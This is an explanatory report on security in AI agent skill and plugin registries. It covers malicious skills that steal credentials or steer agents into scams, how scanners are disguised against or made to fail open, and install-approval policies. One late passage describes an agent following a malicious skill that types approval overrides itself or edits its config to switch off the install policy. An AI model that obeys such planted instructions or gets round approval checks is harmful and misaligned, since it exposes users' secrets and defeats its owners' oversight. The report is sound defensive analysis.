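Signatures might not have stopped the MemTensor attackers, because a release process that signs automatically will sign malicious releases too. In the Paperclip imitation, the public repository for one of the PyPI packages contained harmless code, but its publishing workflow fetched a different file, which the attacker had uploaded by hand, and sent that to PyPI. The workflow authenticated to PyPI with the same kind of statement from GitHub that ClawHub accepts for trusted publishing. The package therefore had an accurate record of where it came from, but reading the repository's source code would not have revealed the malware.

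Of these defences, only repeated scans could detect all three kinds of change before anyone reports harm, but they must be frequent. If 500 people install a skill each day and the registry scans it once a week, up to 3,500 people could install a malicious version before the next scan. The scanner must also open the skill's links and see what users would see. The scam redirects that Manifold found were cloaked, meaning they showed different content to different visitors. The researchers observed them on Macs, so a scanner on a Linux server might have found nothing wrong.

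Renewed consent does least against theft. The MemTensor plugin already ran inside the Gateway and could steal credentials there without requesting anything new.

Registries mostly don't recall packages, which would mean disabling or removing copies that people have already installed. Vercel and GitHub removed the Paperclip clones from their own sites, but users still had to delete the copies on their machines. Even delisting can be incomplete. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* describes a campaign that began in July, and one of the campaign's fake skills was still on skills.sh when the article appeared.

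A platform could go further and switch off a malicious plugin remotely. This would help users who never read security news. But it would also give the platform's owner control over software on other people's computers, and some people choose OpenClaw because they run it themselves. A remote switch can't recover stolen passwords. Zenity Labs advises people whose agents may have run the malware to replace every credential it could have reached.

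### Whether to update automatically

Automatic updates deliver security fixes to people who would otherwise put them off for months, but they deliver malicious releases just as efficiently. Trent recommends turning off automatic updates for plugins wherever the agent doesn't fully verify what it installs.

A short delay is a reasonable compromise for routine plugin updates. Someone who waited three days before installing each new release would have avoided the malicious versions of durabletask and both of the Paperclip attacker's PyPI packages, all of which others caught within hours. The same delay would not have protected against the cloned skills, which stayed malicious for 22 days. A delay also works only if a scanner or researcher examines the new version in the meantime.

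Security fixes should be an exception to the delay. Attackers learn about a flaw from the same announcement as users, so the company's reviewer should read the fix the same day.

Automatic updates are easier to justify for the agent platform itself, because users already have to trust its developers. Claude Code and Codex users could get the fix for Plugin4Shell only by installing a new version of the agent, and nothing in Claude Code's release notes indicated that they needed to update.

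Update settings have no effect on a linked page, because every agent gets the changed version the next time it visits. To guard against such changes, an owner has to limit which sites the agent may contact or require approval before it runs anything it has downloaded. Either rule would probably have stopped AIR's script, unless the owner had approved AIR's site thinking it was Google's.

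## What scanners examine and how accurate they are

Repeated scans can catch harmful changes only if the scanner examines the right material and interprets it correctly. Most scanners combine several methods, which this section compares using an invented third-party plugin called chat-reminders. The plugin posts a user's appointments to a Discord channel. It consists of a SKILL.md file, a script that reads a Discord token and sends the message, and a list of the outside libraries the script needs. The example also includes a malicious copy, whose script sends the token to a stranger's server as well.

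### Five checks on one plugin

The quickest check is for known malware. The scanner computes each file's hash and queries a service such as VirusTotal to see whether any antivirus engine has flagged that file. Chat-reminders passes this check, and so does the malicious copy if its script is new and nobody has reported it.

According to IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), VirusTotal had never received the malicious files from the Windows password-stealing campaign that began in July, although AIR found 413 surviving copies of the malicious skills on GitHub in late November. A lookup works much better after the first report, because one submission can expose every copy that contains the same file.

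In June, VirusTotal (2026) described tools that make these lookups from inside an agent such as OpenClaw. The tools automatically upload compiled programs for analysis but never upload scripts or text files. This helps keep users' work private, and also means an unfamiliar SKILL.md stays on the user's machine. The tools can optionally block files, but only those whose exact hash VirusTotal has already flagged.

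Pattern rules search for suspicious text or code, so they can flag a file that nobody has reported. NVIDIA's free scanner, SkillSpector, has 71 such rules, according to *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete* (Churchill, 2026). A typical rule might flag any file that reads a secret and contacts a server. The rule returns the matching lines and a severity level.

Chat-reminders matches that rule because it must read a token and contact Discord to do its job. OpenClaw's scanner flagged the official Discord plugin as credential harvesting for the same reason. The malicious copy also contacts a second server, but a rule that checks only whether a plugin reads a token and contacts a server gives chat-reminders and the copy the same finding.

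A better rule would track where a secret is sent and flag, for example, a Discord token that goes anywhere except Discord. But someone would have to maintain a list of the right destinations for every service, and a familiar destination doesn't prove that the plugin is safe. Unit 42 describes a group of skills from the first campaigns that used the messaging service Telegram to send stolen cryptocurrency keys to their publisher.

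A dependency check takes the plugin's list of libraries and looks up each version in databases of published flaws. If chat-reminders uses an old time-zone library with a published flaw, the check may return the flaw's CVE number and the version that fixes it. It doesn't examine the plugin's own script, so the honest plugin and the malicious copy get the same result. It also misses unpublished flaws and can report flaws that don't matter in practice, as with the old image library in OpenClaw's memory plugin.

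Bundled libraries can also produce an unmanageable number of findings. In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) describe a SkillSpector scan of everything that the agents at their company, Workloft, load. One rule flagged every JavaScript library bundled in two plugins, producing 5,174 high-severity findings.

A language model can read the instructions and code together and judge whether they fit the plugin's purpose. VirusTotal uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash to read a whole skill package and summarise what it does. A model might treat a Discord token as normal for a Discord plugin but flag the second server in the malicious copy. It usually returns a verdict with a written explanation. It can miss one harmful line in a long document, and it can't detect changes made to a linked page after the scan.

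ClawHub publishes results from its own scanner, ClawScan, alongside those of other scanners. Unit 42 reproduced the audit page for omnicogg, a skill that offered to connect agents to services such as Reddit, Steam and Spotify. The page lists ClawScan, static analysis (checks that read the files without running them) and VirusTotal, and the verdict beside each is "Pass". Omnicogg's README file contained an encoded command that installed Atomic Stealer. (Unit 42's text says ClawScan's audit was still in review in mid-May, so the screenshot may come from a different day.)

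"Pass" in this case meant that the scanners had reported nothing, and users can't tell from it which files the scanners read. ClawHub's audit of the official Discord plugin was more useful because it explained that the plugin showed no sign of malware but contained a function that exposed live credentials.

The last method is to run the plugin in a sandbox with fake secrets and record which files it opens, which programs it starts and which servers it contacts. The two plugins differ clearly in this test, because only the malicious copy sends the fake token to a stranger. A sandboxed run takes more time and computing power than reading files, since an agent has to carry out a task with the plugin. It also records only what happens during the test, so it misses anything the plugin would do later or only for certain users.

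### Precision, recall and false-positive rate

Researchers use three measures to describe how often a scanner is right:

- Precision is the share of flagged packages that are malicious.
- Recall is the share of malicious packages that the scanner flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless packages that the scanner flags.

Suppose a scanner checks 1,000 skills, of which 100 are malicious. It flags 120 skills, and 90 of those are malicious. Its precision is 90/120, or 75%. Its recall is 90/100, or 90%. The other 30 flagged skills are among the 900 harmless ones, so its false-positive rate is 30/900, or 3.3%.

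Precision depends heavily on how common malware is. If the same scanner checks a registry of 10,000 skills and only 1% are malicious, it still catches 90 of the 100 malicious ones but also flags 330 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its precision falls to 90/420, or 21%, so about four out of five warnings are wrong. A flagged skill is still about 21 times as likely to be malicious as one picked at random.

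Most published tests use collections in which at least a third of the skills are malicious, so their precision figures are much higher than users of a registry would see. Recall and false-positive rates carry over better if the test skills resemble those in the registry.

### Tests on labelled skills

*SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares its own scanner with five others. One test set is Guo and colleagues' MalSkillBench, which has 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. Another combines 299 harmless skills with the 157 malicious ones that Liu and colleagues found in public registries and confirmed by running them.

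| Scanner | Recall, MalSkillBench | False positives, MalSkillBench | Recall, confirmed real skills | False positives, confirmed real skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | 26% | 12% | 7% | 4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 91% | 46% | 82% | 26% |
| SkillSpector, rules only | 48% | 21% | 16% | 14% |
| SkillSpector with a language model | 64% | 27% | 21% | 21% |
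| SkillWard | 61% | 0.8% | 7% | 0.3% |
| Skill Vetter | 88% | 51% | 89% | 24% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 91% | 23% | 87% | 17% |
| SKILLLITE | 87% | 5% | 74% | 5% |

Rules alone missed at least 84% of the real malicious skills. Adding a language model to Cisco's scanner raised its recall from 7% to 82%, but the scanner then flagged about a quarter of the harmless skills. SkillWard flagged almost no harmless skills but caught only 11 of the 157 malicious ones.

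SKILLLITE had the best balance. It first uses fixed rules to collect security-relevant behaviour, such as reading passwords or contacting a server. A small language model then reads SKILL.md to work out what the skill is for and what access it should need, and judges the collected behaviour against that purpose. In a test on a third collection, removing the step that works out the purpose cut recall from 96% to 29%, because the model no longer had a purpose to compare the behaviour with.

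Even SKILLLITE would produce mostly false alarms in a registry where 1% of skills are malicious. At the rates it achieved on the real skills, it would catch about 74 of 100 malicious skills and flag about 475 of 9,900 harmless ones, for a precision of 13%, compared with 89% in the test.

The comparison probably understates what some of the rival scanners can do. Ou and colleagues focused on models small enough to run on a user's own computer, and they gave the other scanners the same small model where they could. With a larger model, those scanners might have missed less or raised fewer false alarms. Ou and colleagues also designed the winning scanner, and most researchers who have published similar comparisons likewise designed the scanner that won theirs.

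*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) describes a detector designed to reduce how much of a skill a larger language model has to read. The detector first runs a very small model over the skill and picks the five passages that get the most attention, a numerical weight that affects how much each part of a text influences a model's result. The larger model then judges only those passages. The reasoning is that an agent won't follow a malicious instruction unless the instruction attracts its attention.

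Researchers scanned 134,934 skills from three registries for an estimated $34, and two of them reviewed 359 flagged skills by hand. They judged 131 malicious and 27 harmless. Another 80 were security-testing tools, which are designed for attacks but don't attack the user. The reviewers could not agree on the remaining 121.

The study reports a precision of 83%, meaning that 131 of the 158 skills the reviewers classed as either malicious or false alarms were malicious. This excludes the disputed cases. If all of those were harmless, precision would be 47%. The true figure is probably between the two. The reviewers, two people with security experience, disagreed about a third of the skills even after reading them in full.

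The detector found 109 of the 131 malicious skills, while the same large model found 81 when it read every skill in full. The difference was greatest for skills with a harmful passage hidden in pages of ordinary documentation. But the 131 include only skills that at least one of the two methods had flagged, so nobody knows how many both missed. In an earlier laboratory test, the detector caught 11 of 21 malicious skills.

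Etteib and colleagues also ran SkillSpector and Cisco's scanner on 65 of the malicious skills. SkillSpector detected 13 and Cisco's scanner detected 10. The researchers describe both as keyword scanners, so they presumably ran them without a language model. Their own detector helped select the sample, which biases the comparison in its favour, but Ou and colleagues also found low recall on a different set of skills.

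The same selection problem affects the 76 malicious skills that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed in February. Their detectors for critical problems caught 90–100% of those skills, but the researchers had found the skills by reviewing what their scanner flagged, so a high detection rate was almost guaranteed. They found no false positives among the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh. That sample is small enough that the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and popular skills are probably easier to clear than obscure ones.

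None of these tests used skills adapted to evade a particular scanner. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nine scanners and tested eight with 1,613 real malicious skills, disguised without changing what they did. The more effective form of disguise got past each scanner more than 90% of the time. The broad cause was that scanners assess how a package looks when it arrives and don't read all of it.

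Ji and colleagues then built a scanner that runs skills in a sandbox and tracks where sensitive data goes. It detected 97% of the attacks in a test set of 150 malicious skills, with a 2% false-positive rate, and 87% of a set of real malicious skills. Disguising the skills barely changed its detection rate, whereas the rate for the best scanner that only reads files fell from 99% to 10% on the real skills. A disguised plugin still has to send the stolen token somewhere, and the sandbox records the transfer.

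### How often scanners agree

If several scanners were all accurate, they would mostly flag the same skills. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested this as part of a study of 238,180 skills from ClawHub, skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and GitHub. It compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from skills.sh that all five had examined. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 skills, or 31%. Of those, 6,032 were flagged by only one scanner and 33 by all five.

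The scanners also flagged very different shares of skills. On skills.sh, the rates ranged from 3.8% to 27%. On ClawHub, Cisco's scanner flagged 17% of skills, VirusTotal 36% and OpenClaw's own scanner 42%. Some disagreement is reasonable, because one scanner may look for malware and another for careless handling of passwords. But a user who sees only "suspicious" can't tell which kind of problem the scanner found.

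Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that many findings were false because scanners examine each skill without the surrounding code. A skill that runs commands on a server looks less strange in a project whose other code manages servers. They took skills that both Cisco's scanner and a language model had flagged as serious, and had a model reassess them using extracts from the surrounding GitHub project. Of the 2,887 cases they could check, 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

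That result is good evidence of many false positives, but 0.52% is not a reliable estimate of how many flagged skills are malicious. A case counted as suspicious only if the skill matched its project and the project looked suspicious, so a malicious skill added to an honest project would not have counted. An attacker can also copy an honest project and put a malicious skill in it, as the person who cloned Paperclip did.

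The study had no independent list of malicious skills to check against. Two researchers reviewed 18 of the flagged projects by hand and judged all 18 harmless. If 15% of the flagged projects were malicious, a random sample of 18 would have about a 5% chance of containing none.

In a small test at one company, Workloft, Alfred and Bob ran SkillSpector's rules over 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. The rules produced 276 high or critical findings, not counting those about bundled libraries. Alfred and Bob read all 276 and found no malware. Seven findings accurately described risky settings or instructions. The other 269 were false positives from things like documentation, test files and security tools that contained the patterns they were meant to block.

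In a collection without malware, every malware alarm is false, however good the scanner is. The number of alarms someone has to read matters in practice, and here the scanner raised between two and three per package. It was somewhat useful as a gate, since it blocked nine of ten malicious skills that Alfred and Bob had written as a test. But in Churchill's earlier test at the same company, it had also marked 15 of 53 skills as not recommended for installation, almost all of them official plugins from the makers of the company's own tools.

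### Honest skills with dangerous weaknesses

A skill can be dangerous even if its author means no harm. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) calls a skill vulnerable if it contains an unintended weakness and malicious if someone deliberately added harmful behaviour. For example, an honest author might create a vulnerable skill by telling an agent to follow any steps it finds on a web page, because an outsider could later change the page.

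An October 2026 study covered 1,587 skills from the 75 most-starred GitHub projects that contain skills. The researchers' scanner reported 59 problems, and three analysts confirmed 53 of them, a precision of 90%. The confirmed problems included skipped approvals, leaked credentials and commands that an outsider could choose. The researchers built working attacks for 41 vulnerabilities and reported the ten most serious to the affected developers.

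Much of that precision came from a second check, in which another language model had to quote evidence from the skill's files for each suspected problem and a program verified that the quotations were genuine. This check reduced the false-positive rate on labelled test skills from 33.5% to 4.6%. The study didn't measure how many weaknesses the scanner missed in the 1,587 skills, because the analysts checked only the problems it reported.

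Gandhi and colleagues also looked for dangers that arise only when an agent uses two or more skills. In their example, a backup skill copies SSH keys into a shared folder, and a debugging skill by another author uploads recent files from that folder to a public website. Each skill works as intended, but a malicious web page could cause an agent to use one after the other and publish the keys.

The scanner achieved 98.7% precision and 99.6% recall on a test collection of 1,325 sets of skills. Among real GitHub skills, it found only two dangerous combinations. The first linked a skill that retrieves conversation history to one that sends Slack messages, and the second could disclose a login token. The researchers showed that both could be exploited, but two cases are too few to estimate how common the problem is.

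A registry can't realistically check every combination of skills in advance. ClawHub's 68,096 listings in July formed about 2.3 billion pairs, before counting groups of three or more. Someone with 20 skills has only 190 pairs, so it makes more sense to run this check on the user's computer, where the scanner can read the list of installed skills.

### Malicious skills that passed

Unit 42 found five harmful skills on ClawHub between February and May 2026 that the registry had not blocked, even though it was already using ClawScan and VirusTotal. After Unit 42 reported them, OpenClaw deleted the skills and banned the accounts.

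Two skills posed as assistants for the financial charting site TradingView and led Mac users to a password stealer. Their fake prerequisite closely resembled the one in more than 300 ClawHavoc skills, which researchers had described three months earlier. ClawHub's automated audit passed one of the two skills and returned no verdict on the other. These failures are hard to excuse, since a rule based on the published reports could probably have flagged both.

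The third, Omnicogg, had a README file so large that it exceeded the limits of many scanning systems, which skip such files to save time. A scanner that skips a file could report the package as only partly scanned instead of passing it, so the user would at least know that some of it was unread.

The other two contained no conventional malware. Money-radar steered users towards products that paid its publisher a commission. The other, letssendit, told agents to pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet before the launch of a new token. The operator bought the token first at the lowest price and could sell after outsiders mistook the agents' activity for real demand. A scanner that looks for password theft or hidden programs is unlikely to flag either skill, because detecting the fraud requires working out who profits from the instructions.

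Unit 42's five cases show that harmful skills got through, but they don't give a miss rate, because nobody knows how many other harmful skills were on ClawHub at the time. The same is true of the Windows campaign. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), the fake skill that remained on skills.sh had "PASS" beside three independent security audits. Those three results were less reassuring than they seemed, because scanners that use similar methods can all miss the same thing.

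VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) used 35,878 submitted skills to examine malicious instructions that a person reading the package may not notice.

### Why estimates of "risky" skills differ so much

Estimates of the share of skills with a security problem range from about one in a thousand to almost half, mostly because the studies counted different things.

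| What the study counted | Source | Share of skills |
|---|---|---|
| Any skill that ClawHub's own scans classed as suspicious | Holzbauer and colleagues | 46.8% |
| Skills with a security issue below the critical level, or at any level | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 36.8% |
| Skills with a critical finding from a scanner | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 13.4% |
| Weaknesses that analysts confirmed | Gandhi and colleagues | at most 3.3% |
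| Malicious skills that reviewers confirmed | Etteib and colleagues | at least 0.1% |

(Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe their 36.8% in two ways, which is why the second row is vague.)

The first figure counts raw alerts, including false ones, and the second includes many accurate findings about harmless skills. For example, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues flag skills that read material from strangers, which 17.7% of ClawHub's skills did. A calendar skill that reads invitations would count, although its author has done nothing wrong.

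The bottom two rows include only cases that people confirmed. Gandhi and colleagues also chose popular projects, which may be better maintained than most. Etteib and colleagues could confirm only what their detectors had flagged, so 0.1% is a minimum.

The number of malicious skills found can grow because more skills are scanned. Paubox's *researchers find thousands of malicious ai skills as technique spreads* describes a scan in which the number of malicious skills rose from around 600 to more than 3,000 between March and May 2026, while the number of skills scanned rose from 60,000 to almost 900,000. The share judged malicious therefore fell from about 1% to about 0.3%, perhaps because the researchers had added registries where malware was rarer.

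## How a scan result becomes a block, a warning or no message

A scanner's verdict has no effect until a registry or platform responds to it. The table shows four possible responses, with examples from the rules OpenClaw documented in autumn 2026.

| Response | What the person installing must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Silent approval | nothing | an official plugin requested by its id |
| Notice | nothing, because installation continues | a community plugin that ClawHub has marked "Review" |
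| Warning that needs acknowledgement | confirm before installation continues | a package taken directly from npm |
| Block | choose something else | a release that ClawHub has blocked |

The right response depends partly on how often the scanner is wrong. In the earlier example of a registry with 10,000 skills, blocking everything the scanner flags would stop 90 malicious skills but also withhold 330 harmless ones. A notice leaves every skill available, but it protects only the people who read it and then cancel the installation or remove the skill. A platform can block files that match known malware, because those matches are seldom wrong, and show a notice for less certain findings.

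### When a scan doesn't finish

A scan can also end without a verdict when the scanner crashes, runs out of time or can't open a file. A platform fails open if it installs the package anyway and fails closed if it stops the installation.

Failing closed holds up legitimate packages whenever the scanner breaks. Failing open lets packages through unscanned, which is a risk even if accidental breakdowns are rare, because attackers can cause breakdowns on purpose. Suppose a scanner normally catches 90% of malicious plugins but crashes on a certain malformed file. If it fails open and an attacker puts that file in every plugin, it catches none of them. Omnicogg's oversized README exploited a similar weakness.

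### From warnings to blocks, February to May

OpenClaw's first install scanner was designed to warn users without blocking installation, even if the scan failed. OpenClaw's *security* commit, the February code change that introduced the scanner, lists the patterns it searched for, including obfuscated code, cryptocurrency mining and the harvesting of environment variables. The developers also wrote one test in which the scanner reports a critical finding, a script that downloads and runs a program, and another in which the scanner crashes. Both tests pass only if the installation succeeds and the user gets a warning.

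During set-up, that warning came too late to be much use. OpenClaw scanned the skill's own folder, installed any extra program the skill needed without scanning it, reported the skill as installed "with warnings", and only then displayed the warnings. A user who read about dangerous code therefore had to undo an installation instead of declining it.

ClawHub adopted a firmer rule the same month, when it began sending skills to VirusTotal. OpenClaw announced that ClawHub would approve a skill automatically if VirusTotal's language model classified it as benign, add a warning if the result was suspicious, and block downloads if it was malicious. ClawHub would also rescan every active skill daily.

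The maintainers said that suspicious skills would stay available "for transparency" and that they expected some false positives at first. They also wrote that a clean scan didn't mean a skill was safe. Their caution about blocking was sensible, because blocking every skill that VirusTotal flagged would have made more than a third of the ClawHub skills in Holzbauer and colleagues' data unavailable.

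Publication and scanning ran separately, and it is unclear from the announcement whether people could download a new skill before its first scan finished. By May, OpenClaw was using the label "pending" for unfinished checks and other labels, such as "held" and "quarantined", for releases that were not fully available. This suggests users could install a pending release, in which case the registry also failed open.

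OpenClaw's own installer became much stricter with version 2026.3.31, at the end of March. A critical finding or a failed scan now stopped the installation unless the user added the option `--dangerously-force-unsafe-install`. The rule covered plugins and the extra programs that skills installed through the Gateway. The release notes list the change under "Breaking", the heading for changes that may stop existing set-ups from working (OpenClaw).

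The developers' February tests had required plugin installation to continue when a security scan failed. On 31 March, they described this behaviour as a security flaw in an advisory, GitHub Advisory Database's *Security Scan Failure Does Not Block Plugin Installation (Fail-Open)* (2026). They rated its severity low because a person still had to choose an untrusted package and could see that the scan had failed. OSV's *CVE-2026-41377* (2026) gives the same flaw a medium score of 5.1 out of 10. That score assumes the victim has to do less for an attack to succeed, and it includes some loss of confidential data, which GitHub's assessment leaves out.

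Both ratings look low for a flaw that could end with a malicious plugin running inside the Gateway. The maintainers' reasoning about how much the attacker needs from the victim is fair, but people routinely install untrusted packages, and that is when they most need a scanner. A visible failure also helps only if the user sees it in time to stop and understands that an attacker may have caused the scan to fail.

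The strict rule soon caused problems for legitimate third-party plugins. After the false alarms about official plugins in May, OpenClaw exempted only installs with recorded official provenance. Users had to type the override to install a third-party plugin that the scanner had wrongly flagged. OpenClaw still listed the override among the ordinary install options that month. Its name was alarming, but it didn't distinguish false positives from real threats.

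### The June install policy

In June the developers stopped using the scanner to block installations. According to OpenClaw's *2026.6.2* release notes, an operator install policy replaced it in that role. This policy is a program that the person or company running OpenClaw supplies to assess each installation. In the notes, the developers promise clearer messages but don't explain the change. The false alarms in May are a likely reason.

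According to OpenClaw's *Skills config*, OpenClaw first puts the new package in a temporary location. It then runs the policy program and passes it a description of the request, including the package's name, source and file location. The program must return "allow", "warn" or "block", and must include a reason with "warn" or "block". OpenClaw continues the installation only after an "allow" or an acknowledged warning.

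OpenClaw's sample program is a few lines long and blocks any plugin that comes from a folder on the user's machine. A company could write one that allows only the 40 plugins on its approved list. The program could also run a scanner of the company's choice on the waiting files, which would restore automatic scanning.

If the program fails, OpenClaw almost always blocks the installation. This includes when the program crashes, takes too long or returns an answer that OpenClaw can't read, and no option overrides the block. The default time limit is ten seconds, so with a scanner as slow as Anthropic's, which usually takes up to two minutes, OpenClaw would block nearly every installation until the administrator raised the limit.

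OpenClaw also blocks the installation if a warning has more than 100 findings or the complete message exceeds 4,000 characters, so that nobody is asked to approve a message they can see only part of. Each finding can be up to 1,000 characters long, so four very detailed ones are enough to exceed the character limit. An administrator who passes on a scanner's raw output, such as Workloft's thousands of findings about bundled libraries, will quickly exceed these limits.

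The policy is off by default, so these strict rules apply only if someone turns it on. In April, OpenClaw would have blocked a home user from installing an npm plugin with a critical finding. In July, it apparently would not have, unless the user had written a policy program, which few home users would do. OpenClaw still accepts `--dangerously-force-unsafe-install`, but the option no longer has any effect.

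The change helped companies that have someone to write the program. Home users lost some protection, but probably not much. OpenClaw's scanner looked for fixed patterns, and that method missed most of the real malicious skills in Ou and colleagues' tests.

OpenClaw runs a company's policy when plugins are installed or updated but not when the Gateway starts, so adding a policy doesn't trigger a review of plugins that are already installed. Administrators can run a trial check of the policy with `openclaw doctor --deep`, but this would not have revealed CVE-2026-62193, a flaw that let some callers skip the policy.

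### New confirmations in August

By August, a home user installing from npm had no scanner block and probably no policy. According to the *v2026.8.1* release notes, OpenClaw now partly addresses this by stopping the first time someone installs from an arbitrary source, such as an npm package, a code repository or a local folder, and asking them to review it. Later updates of the same package don't trigger the question.

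This confirmation appears regardless of what the package contains, so a legitimate calendar plugin from npm and one that steals passwords produce the same question. But everyone sees it, and attackers can't avoid it by disguising their code.

The same release let users acknowledge warnings from an install policy. In a terminal, the user must type the plugin's name to continue. OpenClaw then runs the policy program again before installing, in case the package or a rule changed while the user was reading the warning.

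OpenClaw also began to show ClawHub's security audit before installation, with a result of Safe, Review or Blocked. Nobody can install a Blocked release from ClawHub. A release marked Review can be installed after the ordinary confirmation, because the developers chose to inform the user without adding what they call a "second risk gate". The release notes mention removing "obsolete ClawHub acknowledgement retries" from the Android app. Users apparently had to acknowledge suspicious releases separately before, which would make the August rule less strict than the earlier one.

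The audit of ClawHive, a community plugin that lets people control OpenClaw from a phone through a cloud service, shows what a user may now overlook. ClawHub's *Security audit* (2026), from early November, found that the plugin could reveal the tokens that pair devices with OpenClaw, and that it could carry out installations queued by the cloud service without asking for confirmation on the machine each time. The audit advised users to review the plugin carefully before installing it. If ClawHub classed that result as Review, OpenClaw would print the advice and continue the installation.

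ClawHub has changed the names of its scan results, which makes them harder to interpret. They were benign, suspicious and malicious in February, and Safe, Review and Blocked in August. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* lists Pass, Review, Warn and Malicious instead. A user who sees "Warn" on a plugin's page can't easily tell whether OpenClaw will treat it as Review or refuse to install the plugin.

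### How the same plugin can get different treatment

By late October, the response to a plugin depended heavily on how the user requested it. In September, a command with a bare package name, such as `openclaw plugins install example-calendar`, fetched an ordinary third-party package from npm (OpenClaw). The user had to confirm the source and saw no ClawHub audit. By late October, that command fetched the package from ClawHub, so the user saw an audit and no longer had to confirm the source.

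The new default is probably safer, because a blocked release now stops the installation. But it also shows users a notice they can ignore instead of a question they had to answer. ClawHub's block applies only to installations from ClawHub, so if the package is also on npm, a determined user can still install it by adding `npm:` to the name and confirming the source.

Official plugins skip the audit when someone installs them directly, but not when they are installed as part of a Claw. A Claw is an experimental package that contains a whole agent and can include skills, plugins, MCP servers and scheduled tasks. The rule for Claws appeared in the documentation between September and late October.

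If ClawHub marks an official plugin "Review", a person who asks for it by id sees no message, while a person who installs it as part of a Claw must acknowledge the finding. OpenClaw's documentation doesn't explain the difference. One justification might be that someone who types `discord` has chosen that plugin, whereas someone who installs a Claw may not have thought about each plugin inside it. That justifies asking the person installing the Claw to confirm, but it is a weak reason for hiding the finding from someone who asks for the plugin by id.

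### Three approvals with separate options

A single installation can require up to three approvals, each with its own command-line option.

| Option | What the user approves | What still needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| `--force` | the package's source, and replacing any existing copy | capabilities and policy warnings |
| `--accept-capabilities` | the kinds of access the plugin declares | the source and policy warnings |
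| `--acknowledge-install-policy-warning` | every policy warning during this command | the source and capabilities |

Suppose an employee wants to install a calendar plugin from npm that declares a background service, and the company's policy warns about all npm packages. The employee has to confirm that they trust the source, accept the background service and acknowledge the company's warning. If the policy returns "block" instead, the installation fails even if the employee does all three.

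Separate approvals make sense because the employee may know the plugin's author well and still not want a calendar plugin to run in the background. With one general override, like the one OpenClaw used in the spring, approving the source would have meant approving everything else.

The separation is incomplete because `--force` both replaces existing files and confirms a new source. An administrator may put it in a script to reinstall a plugin that has stopped working. If someone later changes the script to fetch a different npm package, the option also confirms the new source without a prompt. A separate option for replacing files would prevent this.

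The acknowledgement option is similarly broad, covering every warning the policy returns during the command, including any that are new since the administrator last read the results. If the policy returns a warning about an old library in March and one about stolen passwords in April, a script with the option will accept both. Running the policy again doesn't help unless the result changes to "block". An option tied to particular findings would be safer, though administrators would have to update their scripts more often.

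### Installs with nobody there to answer

Companies often install software by script, and OpenClaw installs some plugins automatically, so there may be no one to answer a question during installation. OpenClaw usually stops the installation if it needs an answer and can't get one. For example, a script stops at a question about a plugin's source or capabilities unless it includes the matching option.

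Automatic installs can't approve their own policy warnings. In September, administrators couldn't approve these warnings in OpenClaw's graphical interface either, so they had to repeat the installation from the command line or change the policy to allow it. By late October, the interface had an "Install anyway" button for administrators. Unattended installs are still blocked if there is no way to ask for approval.

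When OpenClaw updates many plugins at once, it applies the policy to each one separately. If a company updates 40 plugins and the policy blocks two, the other 38 still get their updates, including any security fixes, and the administrator has two failures to investigate.

The main gap is that ClawHub's Review result doesn't stop an installation. An unattended script that installs a community plugin will print the audit and continue, so the notice has no effect unless somebody reads the script's output. A company can close this gap with a policy that blocks every plugin outside its approved list.

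An agent with command-line access that follows a malicious skill's instructions could type any of the three options itself. OpenClaw would then record an approval that no person had given. Its separate approval system for commands may catch this if the owner has set it to prompt for approval.

A policy block is a better defence, because an agent can't remove it by adding options. OpenClaw also refuses to run a policy program from a file with insecure ownership or permissions. But the setting that turns the policy on is in OpenClaw's configuration file, in the user's home folder. An agent that can edit that file could presumably switch the policy off. To guard against this, an administrator has to protect the configuration file as well as the policy program.

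### Who ends up making the decision

| Situation | Who decides | What the person installing can do |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub blocks a release | the registry | look for the package elsewhere |
| ClawHub marks a community release "Review" | the person installing | read the audit, or ignore it |
| An official plugin skips the audit | OpenClaw's developers | look up the audit on ClawHub |
| The package comes from an arbitrary source | the person installing | confirm or decline |
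| The plugin needs capability consent | the person installing | accept or decline |
| The install policy returns "warn" | the person installing, under the administrator's rule | acknowledge or decline |
| The install policy returns "block" | the administrator | ask the administrator to change the policy |

Between March and June, OpenClaw's developers made most of these decisions for everyone through the scanner's rules, but they have since handed many of them to administrators and users. This suits a company that knows which plugins its staff need. It also means the developers don't have to defend a single rule for both hospitals and hobbyists.

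A home user is usually also the administrator and probably has no install policy, so ClawHub is probably the only thing that will block a plugin because of what it does. Otherwise, the user gets a notice or a question, and OpenClaw's *Security Audits* advises them to use their own judgment before granting sensitive access.

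## Whether users heed plugin warnings

Notices and questions work only if home users pay attention to them, and that attention tends to weaken as users see more warnings. Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they see repeatedly, and it happens without any conscious decision. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention to warnings as people see more of them, especially false ones. It can be rational, because a user who has dismissed twenty warnings about harmless plugins has good reason to expect the next plugin to be harmless.

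Most of the evidence comes from phones and web browsers, where researchers have studied warnings for much longer.

### How attention fades over days and weeks

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at warnings (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*). Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning. The same group then followed people through a working week in two later studies. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) found that the decline persisted across five days (*What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*). Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) found that attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline (*Tuning Out Security Warnings*).

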